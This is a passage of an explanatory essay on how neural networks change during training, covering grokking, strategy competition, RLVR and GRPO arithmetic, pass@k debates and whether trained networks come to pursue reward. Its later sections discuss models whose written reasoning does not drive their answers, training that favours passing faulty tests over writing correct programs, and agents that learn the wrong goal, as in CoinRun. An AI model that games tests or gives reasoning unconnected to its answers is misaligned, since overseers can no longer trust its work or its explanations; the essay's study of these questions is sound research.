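| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

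So the circuit grew for about 8,000 passes while the network still did badly on new problems. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers interfered with the circuit's output. The sudden improvement came only when training removed the memorised answers.

This counts against the fourth claim of the popular account, that success strengthens what was active. The test pairs play no part in training, so only successes on the training pairs could have strengthened anything. But the network was already answering the training pairs correctly from memory when the circuit began to form. If training strengthened whatever had produced those successes, the memorised answers should have grown stronger. Instead they faded, and a circuit replaced them, though it had not yet produced any success the network would otherwise have missed.

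The training loss kept changing the weights even after every training answer was right, because the gradient keeps pushing the probability of each right answer towards 1. The other influence was *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each update and which Rumelhart and colleagues also used in the family-tree network. Here it removed 0.1 per cent of each weight per update, so a weight that the gradient did nothing to maintain would halve in about 700 updates.

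Weight decay penalises large weights whether or not the network's answers are right. The circuit solved the task with smaller weights than memorisation needed, so the training loss supported it as decay weakened the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise divides the network into a family of circuits that generalise and a family that memorise.

Nanda and colleagues support this explanation with experiments on weight decay. Grokking took much longer with less decay, and it didn't happen at all without decay or another method of discouraging complicated solutions. The long delay also depends on a shortage of data. With enough training pairs, the training and test losses fall together.

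### Two strategies that compete and share parts

A network can also replace one successful method with another. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers to label handwritten characters. Each layer had eight *attention heads*, parts that each take information from selected positions in the sequence. The characters came from 12,800 classes, each with a fixed label and 20 drawings. The network received two characters with their labels, then a third character to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two.

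Two strategies give the right answer on this task. With *matching*, a form of in-context learning, the network finds the earlier character that resembles the third and copies its label. This works even when the labels are new. With *recall*, the weights store which label belongs to each character, and the network copies that label from the sequence, which works only if the sequence contains it.

Singh and colleagues told the strategies apart by swapping the two labels in a sequence. Matching then gives the swapped label, while recall gives the usual one. Matching dominated early in training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, and recall eventually took over.

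Matching and recall both gave the right answers on the training sequences, so errors by matching can't explain why recall replaced it. Singh and colleagues suspected that matching was slightly worse in the long run because it had to compare the third character with a different drawing each time, whereas recall always linked that character to the same label. To test this, they used the same drawing for the earlier character and the third, and matching persisted.

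They also exchanged weights between *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved during training. When they put the fully trained second layer into earlier checkpoints, all but the very earliest behaved much as they had originally. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behaviour stopped changing. So the switch from matching to recall happened in the first layer. Under both strategies, the second layer found a label and copied it.

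This sharing helped matching to develop. A new network struggled to learn from data that only matching could solve, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using recall. A second layer from a network trained only on recall could also help, but only if they took it after that network had trained on roughly 10 million to 32 million sequences.

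In the neural race described by Saxe and colleagues, a shared pathway learned faster than separate ones, but in the network Singh and colleagues studied, two competing strategies shared half of their pathways. Training changed the first half of a pathway and kept the second half, which then served a different strategy, rather than strengthening one complete pathway and weakening another. The 12,800 associations used in recall also had to fit into eight second-layer heads, where Singh and colleagues suspect they are in superposition.

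The variety in the training data can determine which strategy lasts. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences. Each sequence followed one of a fixed set of random rules, which gave the probability of each possible next symbol given the current one. The network memorised the rules when there were few, but when there were many it suddenly learned a general method of finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol and using what came after them to predict the next one. This method also worked for rules that were not in the training data.

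With an intermediate number of rules, the network first learned the general method and later replaced it with memorised rules, the reverse of what happened in modular addition. According to Gibson and colleagues, a race between circuits determines the number of rules above which the network generalises first instead of memorising from the start. Above that number, the general method took about the same amount of training to appear however many rules there were.

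### Features that change after accuracy levels off

Pretraining also replaces features that already work well enough. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed three open language models (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM), each with about a billion weights. They used a *crosscoder*, a version of the sparse autoencoder that builds one list of features for several checkpoints, to compare the same feature at different stages of training.

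They studied subject-verb agreement, as in "the scientists say" rather than "the scientists says". For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would reduce the model's preference for the correct word. They then divided each feature's importance between the checkpoints, into shares that added up to 1.

Pythia's accuracy was about 50 per cent after 128 million tokens, no better than guessing, and rose to more than 90 per cent after 4 billion. The table shows the shares for three of its features.

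| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As training progressed, the model relied less on particular words and word pieces and more on grammatical categories. This shift continued after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy on the agreement test had levelled off by then. BLOOM, a model trained on several languages, showed a similar change. Some of its early features worked in only one language, and by the end, languages written in the Latin alphabet shared more of their most important features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, possibly because their rules of agreement are more complex.

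Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts all of the text, not on its accuracy on this test. A model that gets every verb right can still get much better at predicting the rest, so it isn't surprising that its features keep changing. But getting the verb right, the success an outside observer would notice, didn't preserve the features that first produced the correct verb.

These results depend on human judgement, because researchers named each feature by reading the passages that activated it most. The estimates of each feature's importance also come from gradients, and Bayazit and colleagues warn that such estimates don't strictly guarantee that a feature causes the behaviour.

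### Early selection and later calibration

Some features last from near the beginning of pretraining to the end. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues looked for them in two smaller Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026). They trained separate sparse autoencoders on seven checkpoints, from before the first update to after the last, number 143,000, and matched features across checkpoints if they responded to the same tokens.

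New features appeared about 40 times less often per update after the first 1 per cent of training than during it. Stecher and colleagues identified 51 long-lasting features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. Of these, 73 per cent in the smaller model and 59 per cent in the larger one were already present after 1,000 updates, when the models still predicted text badly.

A feature counted as long-lasting if it remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after training began. A feature that first appeared in the second half of training could not qualify, so the definition favours early features. That bias doesn't explain why so many long-lasting features were present by update 1,000.

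The long-lasting features did a large part of the computation. Removing all 51 from the smaller model raised its average loss by 0.90, so the probability it gave the correct next token typically fell to about 41 per cent of its previous value. Removing 49 features with a similar position in the network but a shorter history raised the loss by 0.57. In the larger model, the corresponding increases were 0.52 and 0.14. The uncertainty ranges overlap in the smaller model, so the larger model gives clearer evidence that a long history matters.

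Stecher and colleagues describe the first 1 per cent of training as a period of selection. About a third of the features that lasted were already weakly active before training, which gives some support to the claim that training strengthens what already exists. But the features that lasted were mainly those that responded to many different contexts. In the smaller model, 43 per cent of the most broadly active quarter of features at update 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6 per cent of the least broadly active quarter. They suggest that broad features receive gradients from more places in the text. If so, selection would depend on how often the model used a feature, as in Thorndike's law of exercise, rather than on its record of success.

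By update 1,000, training had largely settled what a feature responded to, but not how it affected the rest of the network. When Stecher and colleagues put the early effects back into the finished models, the loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, about as much as when they removed the features. The remaining 99 per cent of training had adjusted these effects until the features were useful. Kendiukhov describes a similar pattern in research on how models learn facts, where a rough circuit forms quickly and later training refines it without changing its layout much.

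The selection was partly predictable. Given two features at update 1,000, one of which would turn out to be long-lasting, a simple statistical model picked the right one about four times in five. Finding long-lasting features in the whole population was much harder, and only four of the 37 features the model ranked highest turned out to be long-lasting.

### What the tools can miss

The most important long-lasting features in the smaller Pythia model were also the hardest to interpret. Many of them responded to fragments such as broken characters. Removing the 19 that were difficult to label raised the loss by 0.91, though this estimate is very uncertain. Removing the other 32, which had clearer meanings, raised it by only 0.001. A history that covers only the features people can name may therefore leave out much of what the model depends on.

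The choice of tool can also make a simple circuit look complicated. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to searching for waves with the numbers in their ordinary order. If each number is instead written as a power of a fixed base, multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is 3¹ and 2 is 3², so their product is 3³, or 6. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and they show that the network multiplies by adding on circles.

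Nobody knows in advance which arrangement suits a language model. A sparse autoencoder must represent activity with a few features at a time, so it will produce such features even where the model computes in some other way. The tool that Lindsey and colleagues used only approximates the original model, and it reuses the model's attention patterns without explaining them. They report that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can check circuits by intervening on the original model, but only the circuits they have thought to propose.

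Gaps between checkpoints hide other changes. Stecher and colleagues had only two checkpoints from the first 1 per cent of training, one before training began and one after 1,000 updates. A feature that appeared at update 200 and vanished by update 800 would be in neither checkpoint, yet they place most of the selection in this period. Bayazit and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their choice of checkpoints can affect their conclusions.

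The networks these researchers followed through training were also small, with about a billion weights at most. Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku only after it was trained. Their evidence shows how it adds 36 and 59, but not when its two routes formed or which stage of training produced them.

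## Reinforcement learning of language models

Training a language model most resembles trial and error at the stage where the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. In mathematics and programming, this usually means *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A program checks whether the final answer matches a known solution, or whether the code passes a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. The model writes out its reasoning before the final answer, and this reasoning can run to thousands of words, but the program checks only the result.

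In RLVR, a model's responses vary by chance, as SNARC's did, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Training also makes failed responses less likely, which SNARC could not do because its only button was for reward.

### One training step

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced to train a mathematics model. Training on one question goes as follows.

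1. The model answers the question eight times. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. The checker marks them. Suppose two are right and six are wrong.
3. The training program computes the average reward, 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around the average, which is 0.433.
4. It gives each answer an *advantage*, which says how much better the answer did than the others in its group.
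5. It changes the weights to make the tokens of the two right answers more probable and those of the six wrong answers less probable.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for rewards of 1 and 0:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The average is the baseline in the policy gradient. The next table gives the advantages for other results.

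| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CircuitLens* that this makes the choice of training questions central. A model that gets a question right 95 per cent of the time will get all eight answers right in about two thirds of groups, and one that gets it right 1 per cent of the time will get all eight wrong in 92 per cent of groups. The model therefore learns mainly from questions that it gets right only some of the time.

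*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With one right answer out of eight, the division multiplies the differences from the average by about 3, compared with 2 when four answers are right.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Each answer therefore contributes:

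change in weight = step size × advantage × sum over tokens of (rate of change of ln *p* for that token)

Practical versions also average over tokens and answers, and limit how far an update can move a token's probability.

Every token in an answer has the same advantage, but the update affects them unequally. The rate of change of ln *p* with respect to a token's own score is 1 − *p*. With a step size of 1 and an advantage of 1.73, a token in a right answer that had a probability of 0.6 gains 1.73 × 0.4 = 0.69 in score, while one with a probability of 0.99 gains only about 0.02. Training therefore mostly changes scores at the points where the model could easily have written something else.

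### Two kinds of path

RLVR strengthens the path that led to success if "path" means the trajectory, the sequence of words in the answer. Researchers often use the word this way when they write about "reasoning paths". This doesn't imply that the paths inside the network that produced those words grow stronger.

The checker gives one number for a 500-token answer. Backpropagation then calculates how every weight affected the probability of each token, and training multiplies the results by the advantage. A path inside the network that favoured a different word can therefore get weaker after a right answer.

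### Credit across the steps of an answer

GRPO divides credit crudely among the steps of an answer, because it gives every word the same advantage. Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps, one of which works out a quantity it never uses. If the final answer is right, the update makes the useless step more likely along with the other nine. If the first nine steps are sound but an error in the last makes the answer wrong, the update makes all ten less likely. SNARC divided credit a little more finely, giving less to units that had fired longer ago.

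Comparing several answers reduces the problem. Suppose four of the eight answers contain the useless step, one of them right and three wrong. Their advantages add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding, so the step gets no net credit. If both right answers and only two wrong ones happen to contain it, the total is 2.31, and the step becomes more common even though it didn't help. Such chance effects average out over many groups. But if the useless step tends to appear alongside something that does help, such as setting out the problem carefully, it will keep getting credit for the other step's effect.

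Some methods give feedback on individual steps of an answer. PPO, the older policy gradient method, trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in an answer, so a step that lowers the predicted reward can be penalized even if the answer turns out right. GRPO omits this network to save computation. In *process supervision*, a separate model scores each step. GRPO's version rescales these scores, and a step's advantage is the sum of the rescaled scores from that step onwards. If three steps have rescaled scores of 1, 0.5 and −1.2, their advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −1.2, so the second step is penalized because of the third, even though its own score was good.

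### Whether the written reasoning matters

Since the reward in RLVR depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it even if its written reasoning plays no part in reaching that answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They trained small language models on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and problems, and measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training.

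- *Causal importance* is how much the reasoning affects the answer. They cut the reasoning short after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the two are always close, the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.
- *Sufficiency* is whether the reasoning points clearly to an answer by itself. They removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the other model gives the same answer both times.

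In the main experiment, on a Qwen model with three billion weights, RLVR raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and equations that another model could follow to the answer. On a matrix-rearranging task, it became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

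Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these tasks without reasoning, so they also trained it to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended up very low, this worked about as well as training it with reasoning, or better. Each reward had gone to a long text that contributed little to the answer. Something similar happened with Thorndike's cats, whose lick shrank to a turn of the head when its only use was to get the door opened.

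Harder problems may be impossible to solve without reasoning, so the result doesn't show that reasoning generally contributes nothing to the answer. A little supervised fine-tuning on good worked solutions before RLVR raised both measures. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, without lowering accuracy. Training can therefore improve the reasoning, but rewarding only the final answer doesn't guarantee that it will.

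### Evidence that training brings out existing abilities

The fifth claim of the popular account is that learning strengthens something that existed beforehand. For RLVR this is a live dispute, and much of it turns on a measure called *pass@k*. A model passes a question at *k* if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

probability of passing at *k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

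Pass@*k* measures how often a model gets at least one right answer in *k* attempts at a problem. At *k* = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large *k*, it shows whether the model can find a right answer at all. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 72 per cent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them when both were given enough attempts, often tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another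 experiment, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of questions solved within 256 attempts fell.

An example with two questions shows how RLVR can raise a model's average accuracy but lower its chance of solving a question in many attempts. Suppose a model gets question A right 30 per cent of the time and question B 2 per cent of the time, and RLVR changes these figures to 90 per cent and zero. Average accuracy rises from 16 to 45 per cent. But with 128 attempts at each question, the original model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, an average of about 96 per cent, while the trained model's average is 50 per cent. During training, all eight answers to B are wrong in 85 per cent of groups, so most of the updates come from A.

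Yue and colleagues found other signs that RLVR mainly made existing solutions more frequent. On a difficult mathematics competition, the starting model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The starting model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. A model that had instead learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its starting model at every *k*. Those solutions were instructive feedback, and could contain methods the model would hardly ever have produced itself.

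There are two objections to using pass@k in this way. First, a model can guess the right numerical answer after faulty reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the starting model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Second, given unlimited attempts, even a program that chose tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof. They accept this, but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical.

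Chen and colleagues also mention that models sometimes improve even when the reward is spurious, meaning that it doesn't properly track whether answers are right. This finding fits this view, because a model can hardly learn a method of solving problems from such a reward, but the reward could still make it use one it already has.

### Evidence that training adds abilities

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making existing skills more reliable can produce a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It then solves the whole problem about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70 per cent, the model solves the problem about 16.8 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). Making each step a little over twice as reliable therefore makes a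 full solution about 70 times as likely.

They tested this on four made-up symbol systems, including one for knitting instructions and one for the moves of a Rubik's cube, so that the problems were unlikely to have appeared in the pretraining data. Training used only single operations, while the test problems combined two to five. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6 per cent had a success rate of at least one in eight afterwards. The average success rate on that 22.6 per cent was about 60 per cent.

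The product of the success rates on single steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). This supports the paper's explanation. But after training, Llama and Gemma models became less reliable at some single operations they had previously done well, because RLVR maximises the average reward, which can rise when one skill improves and another gets worse.

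The two groups disagree more about what to call the results than about what happened. Failing 128 times doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 per attempt would fail all 128 attempts in 73 per cent of such tests, but would have a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. With more attempts, many of the "new" abilities might have turned out to be old ones by the standard of Yue and colleagues. This argument loses its force for longer problems. If a problem takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time would need tens of billions of attempts to solve it, whereas a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would solve it in about one attempt in eight.

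An experiment that could separate the views would have to test the starting model on the same unfamiliar problems thousands of times, and measure its success on each step as well as on the whole. Three outcomes would mean different things:

- The starting model solves the problem in a practical number of attempts. Training has then made an existing solution more frequent.
- It can do each step but almost never the whole, and the trained model succeeds about as often as its single-step rates predict. Training has then made old skills reliable enough to combine. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.
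- It can't do one of the steps at all, or the trained model does much better than its single-step rates predict. Training has then added a step or a way of combining steps.

The last outcome would be the clearest evidence for new abilities, but it is hard to get from direct reward. GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails, so the improvement would have to carry over from practice on other questions. The length of training also matters. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion weights and left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the starting model.

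### Changes inside the model

If RLVR mainly brings out existing abilities, it should leave most of the network's internal mechanisms in place. Park, Jeong and Kang (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025) looked for the attention heads that matter to mathematical reasoning before and after training. They call a head emergent if it belongs to the circuit they find after training but not to the one they find before. Training doesn't add heads to a network, so an emergent head was already there before training.

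In a small Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions produced many emergent heads. About half appeared within 100 updates, and most of them stayed. GRPO produced fewer, which came and went during training, and their number roughly tracked the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that tests heads and keeps those that help. But each update only changes the weights through backpropagation, without testing any head, and the researchers then see a different set of heads in the circuit.

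Their experiments on individual heads gave mixed results, which make it hard to tell what the heads contribute. Switching off the emergent heads in a 1.5-billion-weight model that had learned from a stronger model lowered its score on a 30-question competition from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one question. Doing the same in a larger model of the same kind raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. In the model they had started from, making the heads that emerged under GRPO 1.3 times as strong raised the score on one mathematics test from 56 to 60, while halving their strength instead raised it to 63.

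Chen and colleagues tested an idea close to the popular account, that training strengthens the reasoning parts of a model that are active. They identified 46 heads in a Qwen model whose removal damaged its predictions on hard mathematics more than on easy sums. If the idea is right, the best training problems should be those that activate these heads most. But on three of five tests, training on the tenth of the problems that activated them least led to scores 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points higher than training on a random selection. Choosing problems by 46 other heads sometimes did almost as well, and the pattern didn't hold for a smaller model, so the results are better evidence against the idea than for choosing the problems that activate these heads least.

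*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found reinforcement learning makes small changes concentrated in relatively few weights, and investigates how small the change can be. The researchers froze all 7.6 billion weights of a Qwen model and trained only a handful of new numbers. Each number controls the strength of a fixed random pattern of changes to the weights, and many layers share the same numbers, so adjusting one number can change many layers at once.

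Training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, with GRPO raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120. Part of the improvement may not reflect better mathematics, since the paper also cites an evaluation in which the untrained model scored 88.2 per cent on the same test. The average over six tests, most of them harder, is more informative. It was 40.3 per cent before training, 50.1 with 13 numbers, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 after ordinary training of every weight.

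### The information in a reward

Morris and colleagues explain why so few numbers might be enough by counting how much a reward can tell the model. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A reward of 1 or 0 therefore carries at most one bit, and *k* attempts carry at most *k* bits. It carries less when the result is predictable. If *p* is the probability of success:

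bits per attempt = −*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂ (1 − *p*)

If the model gets a question right a quarter of the time, each attempt gives about 0.81 bits of information, so eight attempts give about 6.5 bits. At a success rate of one in a hundred, eight attempts give about 0.65 bits. If the model always succeeds, they give none, which matches the zero advantages in GRPO.

A worked solution contains much more information than a reward. If each token carries one bit on average, a 500-token solution carries 500 bits. But many of those bits reflect the writer's choice of words rather than how to solve the problem, and supervised training does not separate the two. Reinforcement learning gives consistent credit only to what distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that this is why it can work with so few trained parameters.

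Training on GSM8K consisted of three rounds of four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, or 90,000 attempts in all. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, while the 13 trained parameters occupy 26 bytes and can hold only 208 bits. The limit of one bit per attempt therefore doesn't by itself explain why 13 parameters were enough. The more important finding is that so little had to change. No general method for solving mathematics problems would fit into 208 bits, so the method must already have been in the frozen weights, and training adjusted how the model used it.

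This fits the view of Yue and colleagues, at least for school mathematics and Qwen models. Llama models needed more trained parameters for the same task, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. A task less like the pretraining text might require a much larger change to the model.

### Solution coverage under evolution strategies

RLVR reduces coverage, the share of problems a model can solve given many attempts, but learning from a score need not have this effect. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared RLVR with evolution strategies, which also receive only scores but vary the model's weights instead of its words. The study used models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights and measured pass@k for up to 128 attempts.

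On GSM8K, RLVR usually did better than evolution strategies with a single attempt. They were typically even at two attempts, and evolution strategies then led by a growing margin. With enough attempts, several of the models trained by RLVR did worse than their starting models, as Yue and colleagues had found, while the models trained with evolution strategies did better than theirs at every number of attempts.

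Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method rewards. A policy gradient directly raises the probability of the answers that succeeded, which favours answers that are already common. Evolution strategies favour weights that still do well after random changes, which doesn't single out one way of writing the solution. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't separate this effect from other differences between the methods.

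The comparison needs independent confirmation. The researchers work at the laboratory that developed this use of evolution strategies, and for the larger models they compared their results with RLVR models that other groups had trained and released. The comparison still suggests that the narrowing depends on how a method uses scores to change the model, since both methods learn by trial and error from the same kind of reward.

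## Whether a network comes to want its reward

In the everyday story, a dog learns to sit because it wants the biscuit, and a network learns because it wants the reward. This version of the story runs three things together. For a language model that learns to write programs by RLVR, they are:

- *The reward*, a number that the training program uses to change the weights.
- *The rewarded outcome*, the event that the number depended on, such as a program passing its tests.
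- *The learned goal*, whatever the trained model pursues, if it pursues anything.

A model pursues passing the tests, rather than just acting from habit, if it finds a new way to pass them after the old way stops working. This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether a model has feelings.

A dog sees, smells and eats the biscuit it gets as a reward, but a language model's reward is not usually among its inputs. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning involve no reward, so the question mainly concerns reinforcement learning.

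### The argument that reward only changes the weights

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a network trained on reward will not generally pursue it. He was thinking of policy gradient methods such as PPO.

1. Reward affects a network only by changing its weights.
2. For this to happen, the network need not observe the reward or represent it.
3. The change makes the computation that led to the rewarded action more likely to occur in similar situations.
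4. That computation is usually about the task. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network has been detecting rubbish and steering an arm, not predicting reward.
5. Training therefore builds up the detecting and the steering. It would build up the pursuit of reward only if thoughts about reward were already helping to choose the robot's actions.

Suppose a person trains this robot by pressing a button, and the robot later works out what the button does. Turner saw no reason to expect the robot to seize the button, because training had never rewarded a decision based on it. A robot that pursued clean floors might even avoid pressing the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons and leave the floors dirty.

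In the popular account, reward strengthens whatever led to it, and the network comes to want its reward. Turner uses the first claim to argue against the second. The first claim is imprecise, since a policy gradient can weaken some of the computations that were active before a reward. But Turner's argument requires only that an update depends on how each computation affected the answer. A representation of reward that had no influence on the answer would not be strengthened when the answer was rewarded.

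*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) restates part of the argument by describing reward as a way of selecting models instead of motivating them. In its example, someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. After enough generations, this produces a dog that sits on command, although none was ever given a treat. The example makes it easier to see that training favours any behaviour that went along with reward, whatever produced that behaviour. But like the comparison with evolution, it misdescribes the mechanism, because training alters a single network instead of selecting among many.

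Ringer is also wrong to infer, from the fact that the model never sees the reward, that a learned goal will obviously not be to get more of it. No animal observes its own genetic fitness, yet a biologist can work out what fitness is and try to increase hers. Turner's second premise is only that a network *need not* represent reward, so it allows that some networks do.

It is disputed whether reward is the goal even for animals. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes that a reward signal gives the mind evidence about how valuable something is, much as light on the retina gives evidence about how far away an object is. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, before tasting it again. On this theory, pleasure produced by pressing a button would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. If this is right, the dog doesn't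 pursue its reward signal either, though the proposal is philosophical and doesn't rest on a new experiment.

### Networks that track reward

Some systems pursue reward by design. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, looks ahead and favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning, which earns it reward. A system that writes sixteen answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest also searches for reward, whether or not the language model inside it does. Turner limited his claim to methods without this kind of search. PPO uses its second network's reward predictions to guide updates, not to choose words.

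A policy gradient can also produce a network that tracks reward, but it doesn't always. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. A network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever every time. If someone then stops the training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling the left lever and gets no reward.

Now suppose that the levers sometimes swap places during training, and that the network's inputs include its recent pulls and the rewards that followed. The network can learn that several failures in a row probably mean a swap, and change levers in response. It still does this after training, when its weights are frozen, so further updates can't be the cause. The same learning rule produced a habit in the first network and the pursuit of reward in the second, because the second could observe reward and got more of it during training by responding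 to it.

A network that never observes its reward may still score higher by aiming at it if the scoring contains mistakes. Suppose faulty tests reject 3 correct programs in every 100. A model that aims at correct programs will score 97 per cent at best, while one that aims at passing the tests could score 100. When the two aims lead to different answers, training favours the higher-scoring answer, provided the model sometimes produces it by chance.

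Turner had already answered the general form of this objection. He argued that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, and that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. This reply works as long as correct programs always earn the reward. With faulty tests they don't, so training favours the aim of passing tests over the aim of writing correct programs. Passing tests is still a rewarded outcome, though, and not the reward number itself.

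The most serious difficulty comes from pretraining. Turner's robot had no concept of reward at first, and by the time it understood the button it already had other goals. A language model starts reinforcement learning after training on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and software tests. It can therefore reason from the first attempt about how a program will mark its answer, and by Turner's third premise, success would strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted that he overlooked this, and he now thinks reward-seeking networks are more likely than he thought in 2022.

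### Running right instead of fetching the coin

The standard example of a network that learned the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In experiments published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach the coin, but when they put it somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end.

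During training, going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward, so nothing in the updates distinguished them. Ringer recalls first thinking that the agent had wanted the coin and then, once the levels changed, wanted to go right. A simpler explanation is that training had produced an agent that went right all along, and nobody could tell until the coin moved.

The CoinRun experiment separates two goals the agent might have learned, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agent pursues reward. An agent that pursued reward and expected to find it on the right would have behaved the same way. There is little reason to think the CoinRun agent had this expectation, since it learned only from the game and had read nothing about training. Language models have read about training, so researchers need other tests for them.

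### Rewards that treat a means as an end

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the network learned to pursue something else. A reward can also be wrong because it treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this can do serious damage even when the learner maximises its reward perfectly.

Their example has three states: a common state, a stepping stone and a goal. The numbers here are for illustration.

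- From the common state, each attempt to move on succeeds one time in a hundred.
- The stepping stone leads to the goal, but each step spent there costs 1.
- The goal earns 100 and then sends the learner back to the common state.

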